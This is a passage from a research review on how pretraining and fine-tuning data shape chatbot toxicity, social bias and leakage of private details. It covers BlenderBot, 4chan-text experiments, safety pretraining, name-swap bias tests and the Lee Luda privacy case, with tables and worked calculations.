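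Xu and colleagues then added safe replies to the training data of the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, either only during fine-tuning or from the start of pretraining. They ran the adversarial test on both versions. The table also shows how often each model changed the subject when given ordinary Reddit contexts.

| Model | Acceptable replies under provocation | Changes of subject on Reddit contexts |
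|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned BlenderBot | 55.0% | – |
| Safe replies added at fine-tuning | 75.6% | 66.1% |
| Safe replies from the start | 68.3% | 97.2% |

Both versions did better than plain BlenderBot. They differed by 13 replies out of 180, which could be chance, but there is no sign that starting early helped.

The model trained with safe replies from the start changed the subject on nearly every Reddit context but on only 0.4 percent of ConvAI2 contexts. The classifier flagged only 16.5 percent of the replies that Reddit users wrote, so the model may have learned to recognise Reddit's style instead of hostility. If the safe replies in its fine-tuning data all followed Reddit messages, while ordinary replies followed crowdworkers' messages, the model could have learned from style alone which kind to give. That would also explain its weaker result under provocation, because crowdworkers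 can ask for something offensive without sounding like Reddit users.

In normal conversations with people, neither model changed the subject, and judges found both about as engaging as plain BlenderBot. When the safe reply was a bland apology, judges preferred plain BlenderBot by 60 to 40. Training safety into the model still worked less well than using a separate classifier to check messages during the conversation. With the same base classifier that labelled the training data, 87.2 percent of replies were acceptable, and a classifier trained on provocative conversations raised that to 94.4 percent. The practical advantage of trained-in safety is that someone who downloads the model can't remove it simply by leaving out a classifier.

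### Keeping toxic text and correcting the model later

Li and colleagues argue for including some toxic text, because their models trained with some 4chan text were less toxic after tuning than those trained without it. In their explanation, a network represents many concepts as directions in its internal state, and when it has more concepts than dimensions, some directions must overlap. Reducing activity along the toxic direction then disturbs other concepts whose directions overlap with it.

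They measure this overlap as entanglement. If *v*ᵢ is the direction for concept *i*, with length 1, its entanglement is

$$\mathcal{E}_i = \max_{j \neq i} |v_i \cdot v_j|$$

An entanglement of 0 means a concept's direction is at right angles to all the others, and 1 means it coincides with another or points exactly opposite. Three concepts in two dimensions each have an entanglement of 0.5 if their lines are evenly spaced, 60 degrees apart. If one is instead 80 degrees from both of the others, its entanglement falls to 0.17, but the other two are then only 20 degrees apart and have an entanglement of 0.94. Giving one concept a more distinct direction therefore pushes the other two closer together.

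Li and colleagues tested whether more data gives a concept a clearer direction. They trained tiny networks, with four internal dimensions, on sequences from three random processes and varied how much of the data came from one of them. When that process was rare, its sequences were more entangled than those from the other two. As its share grew, their entanglement fell towards the average for the other two, about 0.8.

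The 1-billion-parameter models were trained on data containing up to 25 percent 4chan text. Probes, which are classifiers applied to a model's internal states, were on average only about 1 percentage point more accurate on the model trained with 25 percent 4chan text than on the model trained with none. However, the 25 percent model had more attention heads (components that move information between tokens) where a probe was unusually accurate, and those are the heads that matter for steering.

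Steering changes the model's internal state as it writes, without changing its weights. Li and colleagues shifted the activity of 30 attention heads away from the toxic direction, at three strengths. They also tried a prompt asking for respectful output. The table shows toxicity scores from 0 to 100 and the loss on ordinary web text. Lower is better for both.

| Correction | ToxiGen, no 4chan | ToxiGen, 10% 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, no 4chan | RealToxicityPrompts, 10% 4chan | Loss, no 4chan | Loss, 10% 4chan |
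|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.4 | 49.5 | 31.2 | 46.1 | 2.60 | 2.62 |
| Prompt | 32.1 | 29.1 | 31.0 | 24.8 | 2.62 | 2.62 |
| Weak steering | 36.3 | 16.3 | 24.8 | 20.1 | 2.63 | 2.65 |
| Medium steering | 28.3 | 8.2 | 20.4 | 14.3 | 2.72 | 2.85 |
| Strong steering | 19.8 | 2.6 | 13.3 | 7.1 | 2.88 | 3.23 |

At every steering strength, the model trained with 4chan text ended up less toxic than the clean model. But the same strength also worsened its predictions more, and strong steering raised its perplexity from 13.7 to 25.3. It is fairer to compare the models at similar loss, such as the clean model with strong steering (2.88) and the 4chan model with medium steering (2.85). At those settings, the 4chan model is much less toxic on ToxiGen (8.2 against 19.8) but no better on RealToxicityPrompts (14.3 against 13.3). Li and colleagues trained their probes on ToxiGen statements, so if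 steering used the probes' directions, it may have worked especially well on that test.

With steering, adding 4chan text reduced toxicity most when it made up about 10 percent of the training data. Above that share, toxicity rose again but stayed lower than in the steered model trained only on clean data. With preference tuning, toxicity was lowest at 10 to 15 percent. Li and colleagues say the best share will differ for other models and that developers should find it by experiment.

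Strong steering also made the models more resistant to attacks that used automatically generated text to draw out harmful answers. The attacks' success rate fell from 80 to 46 percent in the clean model and from 82 to 38.5 percent in the 4chan model. With 200 prompts per model, the 7.5-point difference between the steered models could be due to chance.

### Marking toxic text during pretraining

Developers can also keep toxic text but mark it as toxic. In an early study, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained 124-million-parameter models on 3.3 billion tokens of mixed text. They scored each sentence with a classifier and put a token before it to mark it as good or bad. To generate text, they started the model with the "good" token. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 with ordinary pretraining to 0.0011.

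Labels let the model learn wanted and unwanted patterns separately, but only as well as the classifier can tell them apart. Suppose 10 of every 100 replies are hostile and the classifier catches 6 of them with no false alarms. Of the 94 replies marked good, 4 are hostile, or about 4.3 percent. Deleting the 6 replies would leave the same 94. Labelling therefore has no advantage over deletion in what the model learns to say after the "good" token, but it also lets the model learn language and facts from the other 6. This fits the results of Korbak and colleagues, who found that filtering was a strong baseline for reducing toxicity but that labelling did less harm to the model's abilities.

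Labelling throughout pretraining also worked better than starting after half or nine-tenths of the tokens. Starting later also meant less labelled text, so the comparison does not separate the effect of timing from that of quantity. None of the methods made the models safe against adversarial prompts. When another language model wrote increasingly effective prompts over ten rounds, toxicity rose with no sign of levelling off.

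Xu and colleagues had tried similar labels on chatbots. When they used labels throughout the pretraining of a 400-million-parameter model and then asked it for safe replies, 6.1 percent of its replies to Reddit contexts were flagged, compared with 16.1 percent without labels. That was close to the 5.8 percent after deleting toxic text. When they added labels only while fine-tuning the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot, the rate fell less, from 10.0 to 8.0 percent.

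More recently, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, scored web pages for harmfulness from 0 to 5 and had a language model rewrite many of the harmful ones. In one example, a page about postcards of lynchings became a conversation in which a parent explains that history to a child. The team turned the worst pages into requests followed by polite refusals, then rewrote those dialogues as short educational articles on why the requests were harmful.

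They pretrained a 1.7-billion-parameter model on each mixture, tuned it to follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and then fine-tuned it on school mathematics. The table shows how often each model complied with harmful requests afterwards.

| Pretraining data | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Unfiltered web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a harm score of 0 | 43.8% |
| The same, with rewritten harmful text | 33.6% |
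| The same, with refusals | 25.1% |
| The same, with moral education | 20.0% |

Deleting everything harmful gave the worst result. Before the mathematics training, all the models looked about equally safe, with attack success rates near zero, so a test at that stage would have missed the benefit of the rewritten data. Adding harmfulness tags to the pretraining data further lowered the rate measured after the mathematics training, to about 8 percent, while adding them only during instruction tuning left it at about 30 percent. The 8 percent also depends on a decoding method that uses the tags to drop candidate replies likely to lead to the harmfulness tag.

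*Generative Data Refinement* (2025) applies rewriting directly to dialogue, using Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 to produce less toxic versions of 100,000 pairs of messages and replies from 4chan. For a chatbot, rewriting only the reply might be better. If the message becomes polite too, the pair no longer teaches the model how to answer hostility.

*IF-GUIDE* goes further and trains the model against toxic text. From its estimates of which text makes a model toxic, it selects about 2 percent of the training tokens as a set *T* and minimises

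$$-\sum_{j \notin T} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j}) + \lambda \sum_{j \in T} \log p_\theta(x_j \mid x_{<j})$$

The first term is the usual loss. The second has the opposite sign, so training makes the selected tokens less likely. The table compares this method with deletion and preference tuning in a 1-billion-parameter model. Toxicity is the percentage of prompts for which at least one of 25 continuations was toxic.

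| Method | Toxicity | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 59.1 | 18.7 |
| Deleting text with listed words | 44.8 | 18.5 |
| Deleting text that a classifier rates as toxic | 35.7 | 18.6 |
| Preference tuning after pretraining | 43.3 | 19.1 |
| Penalising toxic tokens | 6.5 | 22.2 |

Deleting toxic text reduced toxicity here, but penalising toxic tokens during pretraining reduced it far more. This was despite judging the results with the same classifier used for deletion, which should have favoured deletion. The penalty raised perplexity by 19 percent when applied during pretraining. Applying it after ordinary pretraining reduced toxicity about as well and raised perplexity by at most 0.5 percent.

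### How early and how late to intervene

In *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) tested when to introduce the rewritten data, refusals and tags from *Safety Pretraining*. They introduced these after 0, 20 or 60 percent of 600 billion tokens, and used only safe text before that point. They trained another model on safe text throughout.

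With ordinary decoding, the model trained only on safe text was the least safe after pretraining, and the safest models were those that started safety data 20 or 60 percent of the way through. After further training on mathematics, starting at 20 percent was best. With tag-based decoding, starting at the beginning was best, probably because the model had longer to learn what the tag means. A later start also means less safety data in total, but Sam and colleagues note that more safety data did not consistently give a safer model, so quantity alone cannot explain their results.

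The model trained only on safe text also did worse on TriviaQA, a test of factual knowledge. It answered 6.0 percent of questions correctly, compared with 12.7 percent for the model whose training included rewritten harmful text from the start. The rewritten pages evidently contained useful facts, although the two models' averages over seven tests differed by only about 1 point.

In *Similar Models Learn Differently*, Lu, Tang and Cavallaro (2026) looked at the end of pretraining instead. They took a 1-billion-parameter model after 49 billion tokens and trained copies of it on another 500 million tokens of different kinds of text. One kind paired harmful requests with unsafe draft answers and criticism of those drafts. All the copies then had the same instruction tuning, which taught them to refuse harmful requests, followed by preference tuning for helpfulness.

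After instruction tuning, the copy trained with safety text refused no more often than the copy trained with ordinary web text. Preference tuning then lowered the refusal rate by 24.0 points in the copy with safety text and by 32.2 points in the copy with ordinary web text. The order of the data also mattered. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, copies trained on filtered web text and then safety text lost 2.6 points, while copies trained on the same texts in the opposite order lost 12.7.

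The benefit shrinks quickly as pretraining gets longer. It was 9.1 points when the safety text equalled 1 percent of earlier training, 3.0 points at 0.1 percent and 0.5 points at about 0.01 percent. The copy with safety text also refused more harmless requests, and classifier scores showed at most a weak difference in how harmful the two copies' answers were. Part of the apparent gain in safety was general caution, as with BlenderBot's changes of subject.

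Lu and colleagues' result fits what happened with BlenderBot's safe replies. These nearly disappeared after fine-tuning on clean dialogue and came back when Xu and colleagues mixed them into the fine-tuning data. Safety training during pretraining can slow the loss of safe behavior later, but a chatbot apparently also needs examples of safe replies near the end of training.

### Why the experiments disagree

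Much of the disagreement comes from measuring different things. The flag rate measures hostile language, which deletion reduces. Attack success measures compliance with harmful requests, which deletion may increase because a model trained without text about a danger may fail to detect it in a request. Xu and colleagues can therefore find that deletion helps, and Maini and colleagues that it hurts, without either being wrong.

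The benefit of keeping toxic text also depends on how the model is later corrected. On ToxiGen, adding 10 percent 4chan text improved the final score by 20 points with weak steering, 11 with preference tuning and only 2 with supervised fine-tuning. BlenderBot's developers used supervised fine-tuning, so they could have expected little benefit from leaving toxic text in the corpus.

The 4chan result may also not carry over to Reddit, where hostility is harder to separate from ordinary conversation. Li and colleagues did not test the same amount of harmless forum text in place of the 4chan text, so some of the benefit may come from training on more informal conversation. The classifier flagged about 30 percent of the examples in Xu and colleagues' corpus, three times the share of 4chan text that worked best, although most flagged Reddit comments are presumably much milder.

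Whether toxic text needs labels is less clear. Li and colleagues tested two methods that label each sentence's toxicity in the pretraining data, and both produced more toxic models than weakly steering the 4chan model did. But if those methods used only the clean corpus, they had little toxic text to label. None of these experiments combined labelled 4chan text with steering.

The models trained in *IF-GUIDE* hardly predict toxic words, even in their inner layers, but they still distinguish toxic prompts from harmless ones. When the researchers shifted the internal state against the direction that separates the two kinds of prompt, toxicity rose to 100 percent, which suggests that the model was using the distinction to suppress toxic output. The scarcity of toxic words in the inner layers seems to contradict the idea that a model needs a clear concept of toxicity, but both results are compatible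 with a model that learns to recognize toxic text and also learns not to write it.

All of these models have fewer than 3 billion parameters, and only Xu and colleagues fine-tuned theirs on clean dialogue. Their results suggest that, for a chatbot trained in two stages, it is better to keep some hostile messages, give them safe replies and repeat those replies during fine-tuning. The safe replies should vary instead of always being the same offer to change the subject. The fine-tuning data should also include ordinary replies to harmless Reddit messages, so that the model cannot use a message's style to determine when to give a safe reply.

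## Social bias and private information carried over from the corpus

A chatbot can be polite to everyone and still treat people differently. In *Hi, my name is Martha*, Smith and Williams (2021) had two copies of the 2.7-billion-parameter BlenderBot talk to each other. One copy was assigned the character of a mother of three who worked as an officer, but it said it was a stay-at-home mother. When a copy introduced itself as Latonya, the other said it had never heard of anyone with that name. A safety classifier flagged only 0.23 percent of the lines in such conversations, so a low flag rate does not show that a chatbot treats people equally.

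BlenderBot and DialoGPT both show measurable social bias, but the studies that found it did not compare a model before and after fine-tuning on clean dialogue. Experiments with other models suggest that a model's behavior depends mainly on the fine-tuning data for subjects which that data covers well, and on pretraining for other subjects. Private information poses a similar problem, because a short fine-tuning stage does little to make a model forget a phone number it memorized in pretraining.

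Researchers usually measure bias by counting gendered words, by changing the name a speaker gives, or by comparing the probabilities a model assigns to two sentences that differ only in the group they mention.

### Gendered words

Xu and colleagues counted how many replies contained a word from a list of male or female words. The table gives percentages of replies.

| Replies from | Reddit, male | Reddit, female | ConvAI2, male | ConvAI2, female |
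|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 14.2 | 5.15 | 8.1 | 6.2 |
| BlenderBot 2.7B, fine-tuned | 10.4 | 2.7 | 4.3 | 4.1 |
| The same, with a control token | 4.4 | 1.5 | 0.8 | 1.6 |

The fine-tuned model used fewer gendered words than people did. On ConvAI2 contexts, it used male and female words about equally often. On Reddit contexts, 3.9 times as many of its replies contained male words as female words, compared with 2.8 times for Reddit users. That difference may be due to chance, since only about 54 of the model's 2,000 replies contained a female word. The table has no row for the pretrained-only model, so it doesn't show whether fine-tuning made the model more balanced.

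Xu and colleagues added the control token, a label, to each context during further fine-tuning to indicate whether the reply contained male words, female words, both or neither. When the model was in use, they always gave it the label for neither. The model followed such labels fairly well. With the female-only label, 68.4 percent of its replies to ConvAI2 contexts contained a female word.

The "neither" label more than halved the use of male words on Reddit contexts, but male words were still about three times as common as female ones. Perplexity on clean dialogue rose from 8.8 to 9.7, but judges found the model as engaging as before. The label also cut the share of replies flagged on Reddit contexts from 10.0 to 5.3 percent, though it did not help in the adversarial test.

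Counting gendered words is a crude way to measure bias, because a reply about someone's brother should contain "he", and a chatbot that never writes "she" can still give stereotyped replies, such as bringing up shopping because the user is a woman. Xu and colleagues also note that their fixed list covers only explicitly male and female words.

### Changing the name

Smith and Williams tested for assumptions of that kind in roughly a million conversations between two copies of BlenderBot. In each conversation, one copy opened with "Hi! My name is" and a name from a list. Both copies' characters were chosen at random, so any consistent difference between conversations that opened with a man's name and those that opened with a woman's must come from the names.

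The models overused words such as "mom", "mall", "fashion" and "waitress" after women's names, and "salesman", "finance", "poker" and "engineering" after men's names. A classifier that guessed the gender of the opening name from each later line was right 51.4 percent of the time, compared with the 50 percent expected if names made no difference. It beat chance by 0.15 percentage points for names that both sexes often use, and by 1.53 points for names that almost always belong to one sex. Some of this effect may come from the models repeating the name, since "Danielle" and "Josh" top the lists of overused words.

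Smith and Williams also compared models of different sizes. The job column below shows how closely the gender of the opening name matched the United States gender balance of any job that came up. The last column uses StereoSet, a collection of sentence pairs in which one sentence is more stereotyped. It shows the percentage of pairs in which the model assigned a higher probability to the more stereotyped sentence, minus 50.

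| Model | Classifier accuracy above 50% | Correlation with real jobs | StereoSet, above 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| BlenderBot 2.7B | 1.40 | 0.58 | 13.8 |
| BlenderBot 400M | 0.20 | 0.20 | 7.7 |
| BlenderBot 90M | 0.57 | 0.02 | 9.4 |
| DialoGPT, tuned on ConvAI2 | 0.57 | 0.23 | – |

The largest model was the most biased on all three measures, perhaps because it had learned more about which names, jobs and hobbies go together. But the 400-million-parameter model, which Smith and Williams trained to imitate the largest one, was less biased than the smallest model on two of the measures, so bias did not rise steadily with size.

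Replies also varied with the race or ethnicity associated with a name. Of the first replies containing "real name", 96 percent followed names associated with Black Americans. Of those containing "interesting name", 64 percent followed names associated with Asian Americans and Pacific Islanders, and almost none followed names associated with white people. Such percentages need checking against the conversations themselves. For example, 92 percent of the replies containing "that name" followed names associated with white people, mainly because BlenderBot had one odd reply, all in capitals, to people called Martha.

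To reduce the bias, Smith and Williams fine-tuned BlenderBot on its own conversations after replacing each opening name with a random one. This cut the classifier's accuracy from 1.40 to 0.15 points above chance, while the same training without the replacement cut it only to 1.10. Replacing names helped little when speakers introduced themselves with an adjective and a gendered noun such as "woman". Accuracy was then 2.32 points above chance with the replacement and 2.47 without it. Penalising the model for writing words it overused with one gender worked better in that case, with accuracy 1.26 points above chance.

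### Stereotypes that a blocklist misses

*RedditBias* (Barikeri, Lauscher and colleagues, 2021) builds its sentence pairs from real Reddit comments. The researchers searched for comments that linked a group to a stereotype, such as Jews to greed, and annotators marked which expressed the stereotype. The researchers then replaced the group's name with that of a dominant group, turning "everyone knows jews are greedy" into a sentence about Christians. They count a model as biased if it consistently gives the original sentences lower perplexity than the altered ones.

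Barikeri and colleagues tested the smallest DialoGPT, with 117 million parameters, on five kinds of stereotype. It showed significant bias against Jews and Muslims. The gender result leaned towards the stereotype, and the race and sexual orientation results leaned the other way, but none of the three was significant. They suggest that DialoGPT's blocklist removed much of the openly offensive text about race and sexuality, while religious stereotypes survived because people often express them in ordinary words. That is plausible, but they had no DialoGPT trained without the blocklist for comparison.

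The insignificant results do not show that the model was free of those biases, because the score also depends on how common each group's name is. Suppose a model gives a minority's name a probability of 1/1,000 and "Christians" 1/400, and then gives "greedy" a probability of 1/50 after the minority's name and 1/100 after "Christians". If the other words are equally likely, the two sentences differ by these factors:

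$$\frac{1}{1{,}000}\times\frac{1}{50}=\frac{1}{50{,}000} \qquad\text{and}\qquad \frac{1}{400}\times\frac{1}{100}=\frac{1}{40{,}000}$$

The sentence about Christians is more probable overall, although the model is twice as likely to call the minority greedy.

Barikeri and colleagues removed the religious bias by fine-tuning DialoGPT on both versions of each sentence, with little effect on its performance in two dialogue tasks. But for stereotypes on which DialoGPT had shown no significant bias, this method and three others tended to create the reverse stereotype. For example, "criminal" became more strongly linked with "caucasian". The survey *Datasets for Fairness in Language Models* (2025) credits RedditBias with showing how bias appears in real conversation.

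### Which stage the bias comes from

Swapping the fine-tuning data between two models is a direct way to separate the effects of pretraining and fine-tuning. Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) call this cross-tuning in *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*. They fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, separately on Tulu-2, which consists of conversations with an assistant, and on Flan, which covers over 1,000 language tasks. They used three random seeds for each combination of model and dataset, which gave twelve models.

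They then measured 32 cognitive biases, meaning systematic errors of judgment. One example is preferring a treatment with a 90 percent survival rate to one with a 10 percent death rate. Only a few, such as stereotyping and favouring one's own group, are social biases. Each score compares a model's answers to a neutral prompt with its answers to one designed to trigger the bias.

The scores place each model at a point in a 32-dimensional space. If pretraining matters more, models with the same pretraining should lie close together. If fine-tuning matters more, models with the same fine-tuning data should. The silhouette score measures how well a grouping fits. For one model it is

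$$\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

where *a* is its average distance to models in its own group and *b* its average distance to models in the other. A score of 1 means perfectly separate groups, and 0 means no separation.

| Models grouped by | Distance within groups | Distance between groups | Silhouette |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 1.183 | 1.327 | 0.104 |
| Fine-tuning data | 1.235 | 1.282 | 0.028 |
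| Chance | 1.253 | 1.267 | 0.014 |

Itzhak and colleagues conclude that pretraining is the main source of the biases. It clearly mattered more than the fine-tuning data, but models with the same pretraining were only about 11 percent closer to each other than to the other models. OLMo and T5 also differ in size and design, so the effect may not come from their pretraining data alone. In the main experiment, the researchers trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole network, which may have limited what fine-tuning could change, but they found the same pattern in fully fine-tuned versions of Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B released by other developers.

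Steed, Panda and colleagues (2022), in *Upstream Mitigation Is Not All You Need*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They fine-tuned RoBERTa, a language model similar to BERT, to identify people's occupations from over 400,000 online biographies and, separately, to detect toxic comments on Wikipedia. Even after they removed pronouns from the biographies, the occupation classifier recognised surgeons 1.3 times as often when the text had originally used "he" as when it had used "she".

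Steed and colleagues applied a method for removing bias from the pretrained model's word representations, added random noise to them, and skipped pretraining altogether, but the occupation classifier's biases stayed much the same. The fine-tuning data explained them better. When the share of women in an occupation's biographies was 10 percent higher, the classifier's success with women relative to men was 6.5 percent higher.

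But pretraining still mattered when the fine-tuning data didn't mention a group at all. Steed and colleagues deleted every mention of groups such as gay or Jewish people from the toxicity data. This reduced bias against those groups only in models without pretraining. The pretrained model classified the single word "gay" as toxic, which they suspect it learned from insults on the web.

The two studies are compatible if the influence of fine-tuning depends on how much of its data bears on the behaviour being tested. As a rough picture, let pretraining count as much as *m* relevant examples, and let the fine-tuning set contain *n* relevant examples. The resulting bias is then

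$$b = \frac{m\,b_{\text{pre}} + n\,b_{\text{fine}}}{m+n}$$

where *b*<sub>pre</sub> and *b*<sub>fine</sub> are the biases each stage would produce alone. If *m* is 1,000, then 99,000 relevant examples give fine-tuning 99 percent of the influence, while 10 give it about 1 percent. Every biography in Steed and colleagues' data teaches the model to identify occupations, so *n* is large. Deleting all mentions of a group makes *n* zero. In Itzhak and colleagues' experiment, few of the fine-tuning examples are likely to involve the decisions in the test, so *n* is small.

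Steed and colleagues found that balancing the numbers of men and women in each occupation did not reduce bias, probably because the biographies still described them differently. However, *On Transferability of Bias Mitigation Effects in Language Model Fine-Tuning* (2020) found that an extra round of fine-tuning to reduce bias, done before the last stage of training, could still have an effect after the model had learned a new task.

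For BlenderBot, this suggests that the clean corpora strongly influence its responses about hobbies and family, which crowdworkers discuss often. Reddit probably has more influence on its responses about religious or sexual minorities. Later fine-tuning for another purpose could bring back some Reddit patterns.

### Bias in the clean corpus

The clean corpus has biases too. Crowdworkers used male words in 8.1 percent of their ConvAI2 replies and female words in 6.2 percent, a smaller imbalance than on Reddit but in the same direction. The instruction to get to know each other led the ConvAI2 workers to talk about jobs and hobbies, the subjects on which BlenderBot's stereotypes about names are easiest to see. The rule against toxic and biased language may leave the model with few examples of how to answer someone who describes facing discrimination.

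Smith and Williams cite research showing that workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site are reasonably diverse, but warn that these workers may not match the people a chatbot affects. Researchers could measure the clean corpus's contribution by fine-tuning the same pretrained model on conversations from different groups of workers, or on conversations written under different instructions, and comparing the results.

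Safety rules can also lead a chatbot to treat people differently. Xu and colleagues built a classifier that made BlenderBot change the subject when a conversation turned to religion or other sensitive topics. Someone who mentions going to church would get a different conversation from someone who mentions going to the gym. In the engagingness test, judges preferred plain BlenderBot to this version by 63 to 37.

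### Lee Luda

The source corpus for the South Korean chatbot Lee Luda consisted of private messages. Scatter Lab launched the chatbot on Facebook Messenger on 23 December 2020 in the character of a 20-year-old student, and it attracted 750,000 users in 20 days, according to PinkNews' *AI chatbot Lee Luda pulled after it started 'really hating' lesbians* (2021). It told one user that it hated lesbians and found them disgusting, and it used a racial slur for Black people, as The Next Web reported in *Chatbot shut down after saying it 'really hates lesbians'* (2021). Articles in the AI Incident Database describe it giving out names, addresses and bank account numbers. Scatter Lab suspended it within weeks.

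Scatter Lab had trained Luda on about 9.4 billion messages from 600,000 users of KakaoTalk, a Korean messaging app, collected through two other apps, Text At and Science of Love. The Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea* describes the 28 April 2021 ruling by the country's privacy regulator. The apps' terms mentioned "New Service Development", but the regulator decided that users could not have understood this to mean their messages would train a chatbot. It also found that Scatter Lab had made no effort to delete or encrypt names, phone numbers and addresses. The company had said that its software removed such details but missed some names, depending on the context.

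The regulator found eight violations and imposed penalties of 103.3 million won, about $92,900. One violation concerned models that Scatter Lab had posted on the code-sharing site GitHub along with 1,431 messages, which revealed 22 first names and 34 locations.

A civil case followed, and on 12 June 2025 a Seoul court rejected Scatter Lab's argument that its training counted as scientific research and therefore needed no consent, according to Hogan Lovells' *South Korea*. The court awarded each affected user between 100,000 and 400,000 won. The company appealed, as Lee (2025) reported in *South Korean AI developer appeals court-ordered payouts in data-breach lawsuit*.

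Unlike BlenderBot, which wrote its own replies, Luda chose them from a database of 100 million real messages by women in their twenties. If one of those messages contained an address, Luda could reveal it even if no network had memorised it. The leaks therefore look mainly like a failure to clean the database, although one article in the AI Incident Database says only that the details "probably" came from users' conversations.

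Luda sent a biased reply only when the database contained a hostile sentence and the trained model ranked that sentence as a good answer to the user's message. Fine-tuning on clean dialogue might have improved the ranking, but it would not have removed any messages from the database. Deleting a message from the database would have stopped Luda from sending it, whatever the ranking model had learned.

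### Memorised details after fine-tuning

A chatbot that generates its replies instead of retrieving them from a database can still store text from the source corpus in its weights. If a phone number appears often enough in the corpus, the model can lower its pretraining loss by memorising it. The clean dialogue does not contain the number, so fine-tuning never directly trains the model to avoid it. Fine-tuning may still erase the number as it changes the weights for other reasons, but this is not guaranteed.

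Fine-tuning can make a model much less likely to reproduce a private detail and still leave the detail recoverable. Suppose a pretrained model gives each correct digit of a ten-digit number a probability of 0.9, given the digits before it. The probability that it writes the whole number is then 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 percent. If fine-tuning lowers the probability of each digit to 0.7, the total falls to about 2.8 percent. That is about a twelfth of the original probability, but still far higher than the one-in-ten-billion chance of a random guess. A system that always picks the most probable next digit would still write the number in full.

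Fine-tuning made models forget some of the leaked test answers they had memorised, which is indirect evidence that it can also erase personal details. But this may not hold for a phone number that occurs only a few times in a huge corpus. Replaying the source corpus during fine-tuning would probably slow the forgetting.

A test for leaked personal details has to compare the chatbot's output with the source corpus, since a model can invent a realistic address. It also needs many prompts and many sampled replies, because a short test will usually miss a detail that appears in 1 reply in 1,000. Removing personal details before pretraining avoids relying on fine-tuning to erase them, but automatic removal can be incomplete, as it was when Scatter Lab's software missed some names.
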